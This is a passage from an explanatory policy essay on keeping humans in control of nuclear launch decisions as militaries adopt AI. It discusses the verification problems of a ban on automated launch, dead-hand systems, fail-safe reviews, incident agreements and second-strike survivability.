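A government could keep most of these promises and still make its nuclear forces very dangerous. They allow pre-delegation, since an officer is human, and launch on warning, provided a person gives the order. A promise that restricts only AI might also miss an old-fashioned trigger made of pressure sensors and a telephone line. The Biden–Xi wording is better here, because a fixed trigger takes the decision out of human hands as much as a language model would.

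Human control may also exist only in name, as when an officer approves every recommendation the AI makes. Isabelle Williams argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) that it is unclear what human control means when leaders depend on AI assessments, or when AI has shortened decision times so much that leaders need it to keep up.

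In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it analyse huge amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quotes this in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The statement doesn't show that software recommends launches. But the same command analyses the data and prepares the president's options, which makes it harder to interpret AI Frontiers' claim that militaries are adopting AI but not "integrating it into nuclear decisions".

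### Can anyone check?

Schwartz and Horowitz think a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. Governments are unlikely to share their launch software. Even if they did, inspectors would need to know that the missiles really used the version they were shown, and that nobody would replace it after the inspection.

Older treaties covered things inspectors could count. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed up to eighteen inspections a year. Inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried, but they had no right to examine how a launch order reached it. The treaty expired in February 2026.

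Hardware might be easier to check than software. If a missile cannot launch until two people turn keys by hand, and no radio signal can bypass the keys, an inspector could in principle confirm this by looking at the wiring. That requirement would rule out a system like Perimeter, whose command rockets were supposed to launch missiles without their crews. But few governments would let a rival's engineers study a launch centre, and the inspectors still couldn't tell whether the crew had orders to obey a computer.

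Verification matters less when a violation only works if others know about it. A government that wants to frighten NATO with an automatic system has to tell NATO about it, which would reveal that it had broken the ban. If it wants only to guarantee retaliation, it can keep the system secret, though the system then won't deter anybody. It might try to deter a rival without admitting the violation, by denying the system in public and letting the rival's spies find out. A ban would therefore work best against the open threat in the Estonia scenario and worst against a hidden dead hand.

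### What might help

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend a binding agreement to ban automated launch decisions among as many nuclear powers as possible, even without reliable inspections. Breaking a formal promise has worse consequences for a country than breaking an informal one, and each country could write the ban into its own law. Governments could also threaten sanctions against any country that automates the decision.

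A ban has poor political prospects. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia helped produce an agreement that left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Those talks concerned a different kind of weapon, but they involved two of the governments that matter most. The deeper problem, according to Horowitz, is that states unsure of their second-strike forces may refuse to sign. A ban might then cover the United States, which never wanted to delegate launch decisions, but not North Korea, which might one day do so.

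A ban would still change the calculation for governments in between. In the earlier example, automation looked worthwhile to a government that put its chance of being disarmed above 2%. If breaking a ban brought sanctions that counted as a loss of 3, that threshold would rise to 5%. A government that put the chance at 10% would still automate. If better-protected forces lowered its estimate to 1%, it would have no reason to automate, with or without a treaty.

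Countries can conduct fail-safe reviews without a treaty. In these reviews, independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear systems for ways that an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised person could cause a launch. Williams wants every nuclear state to conduct new reviews that take account of AI. Past reviewers could assume that equipment mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test it properly, but she doubts either assumption still holds. She also observes that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI.

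A useful review would trace a false signal from a sensor to the president's briefing and check whether two apparently separate reports came from the same program. It could also send officers unannounced false alarms during exercises and count how many they rejected. That would give a government some idea of whether its human in the loop would catch errors. The findings would have to stay secret, so a review could make a country safer without reassuring its rivals. It also couldn't restrain a leader who understands the risks and still wants automation.

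Confidence-building measures are meant to provide some of that reassurance. These modest arrangements, such as notifications and agreed rules of conduct, help rivals avoid a war neither wants. About sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Governments would exchange information about such systems and tell each other when one malfunctions. He thinks the naval agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only slightly, and that an AI version would work best in peacetime.

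The new US–China channel could grow into something like this. It would be valuable if each side's warning software were reacting to the other's, because someone could phone and explain. But the other side would have to believe the caller, and a government planning a real attack would have good reason to blame its first missile on a software error. Regular, honest reports about minor accidents might make a government's explanation of a serious accident more believable.

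Giving leaders more time would more directly reduce the pressure to automate. AI Frontiers notes that people under stress tend to seize on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. A government can gain time by planning to wait for confirmed explosions before it retaliates, or by keeping some missiles in a state from which they would need hours to be ready for launch. Both steps carry risks. Missiles in silos may not survive the wait, and if both sides began readying their missiles during a crisis, each could interpret the other's preparations as an attack.

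It is much easier for a country to wait before launching if its weapons and communications will survive an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore call stronger second-strike forces the most reliable protection against automated threats. They also expect a country with such forces to find a dead hand less attractive.

Kimball makes the main objection to this in his speech. He warns that, with New START gone, the United States and Russia could enlarge their arsenals for the first time in decades and set off an arms race without limits. He argues that every nuclear state already has more than enough weapons to deter an attack. A further difficulty is that a new submarine, though hard to find, may carry missiles accurate enough to destroy a rival's silos. The country that builds it feels safer, but the rival has less confidence in its own forces and, by Horowitz's reasoning, more reason to automate.

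How serious this is depends on what a government buys. Spare transmitters, buried cables and mobile command posts make retaliation more certain without adding warheads. So does moving existing warheads from silos to submarines, although the accuracy problem remains. Britain deals with decapitation very cheaply, by having each prime minister write letters of last resort to its submarine captains.

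South Korea has openly planned to strike North Korea's leadership if the North attacks with nuclear weapons. This may help deter an attack, but it also gives Kim Jong Un a reason to want retaliation that doesn't depend on his survival. Washington and Seoul could weaken that reason by talking less about killing him and by not threatening his communications. If he felt safer, he might leave the launch decision with people, but he might also take more risks with conventional attacks on the South.
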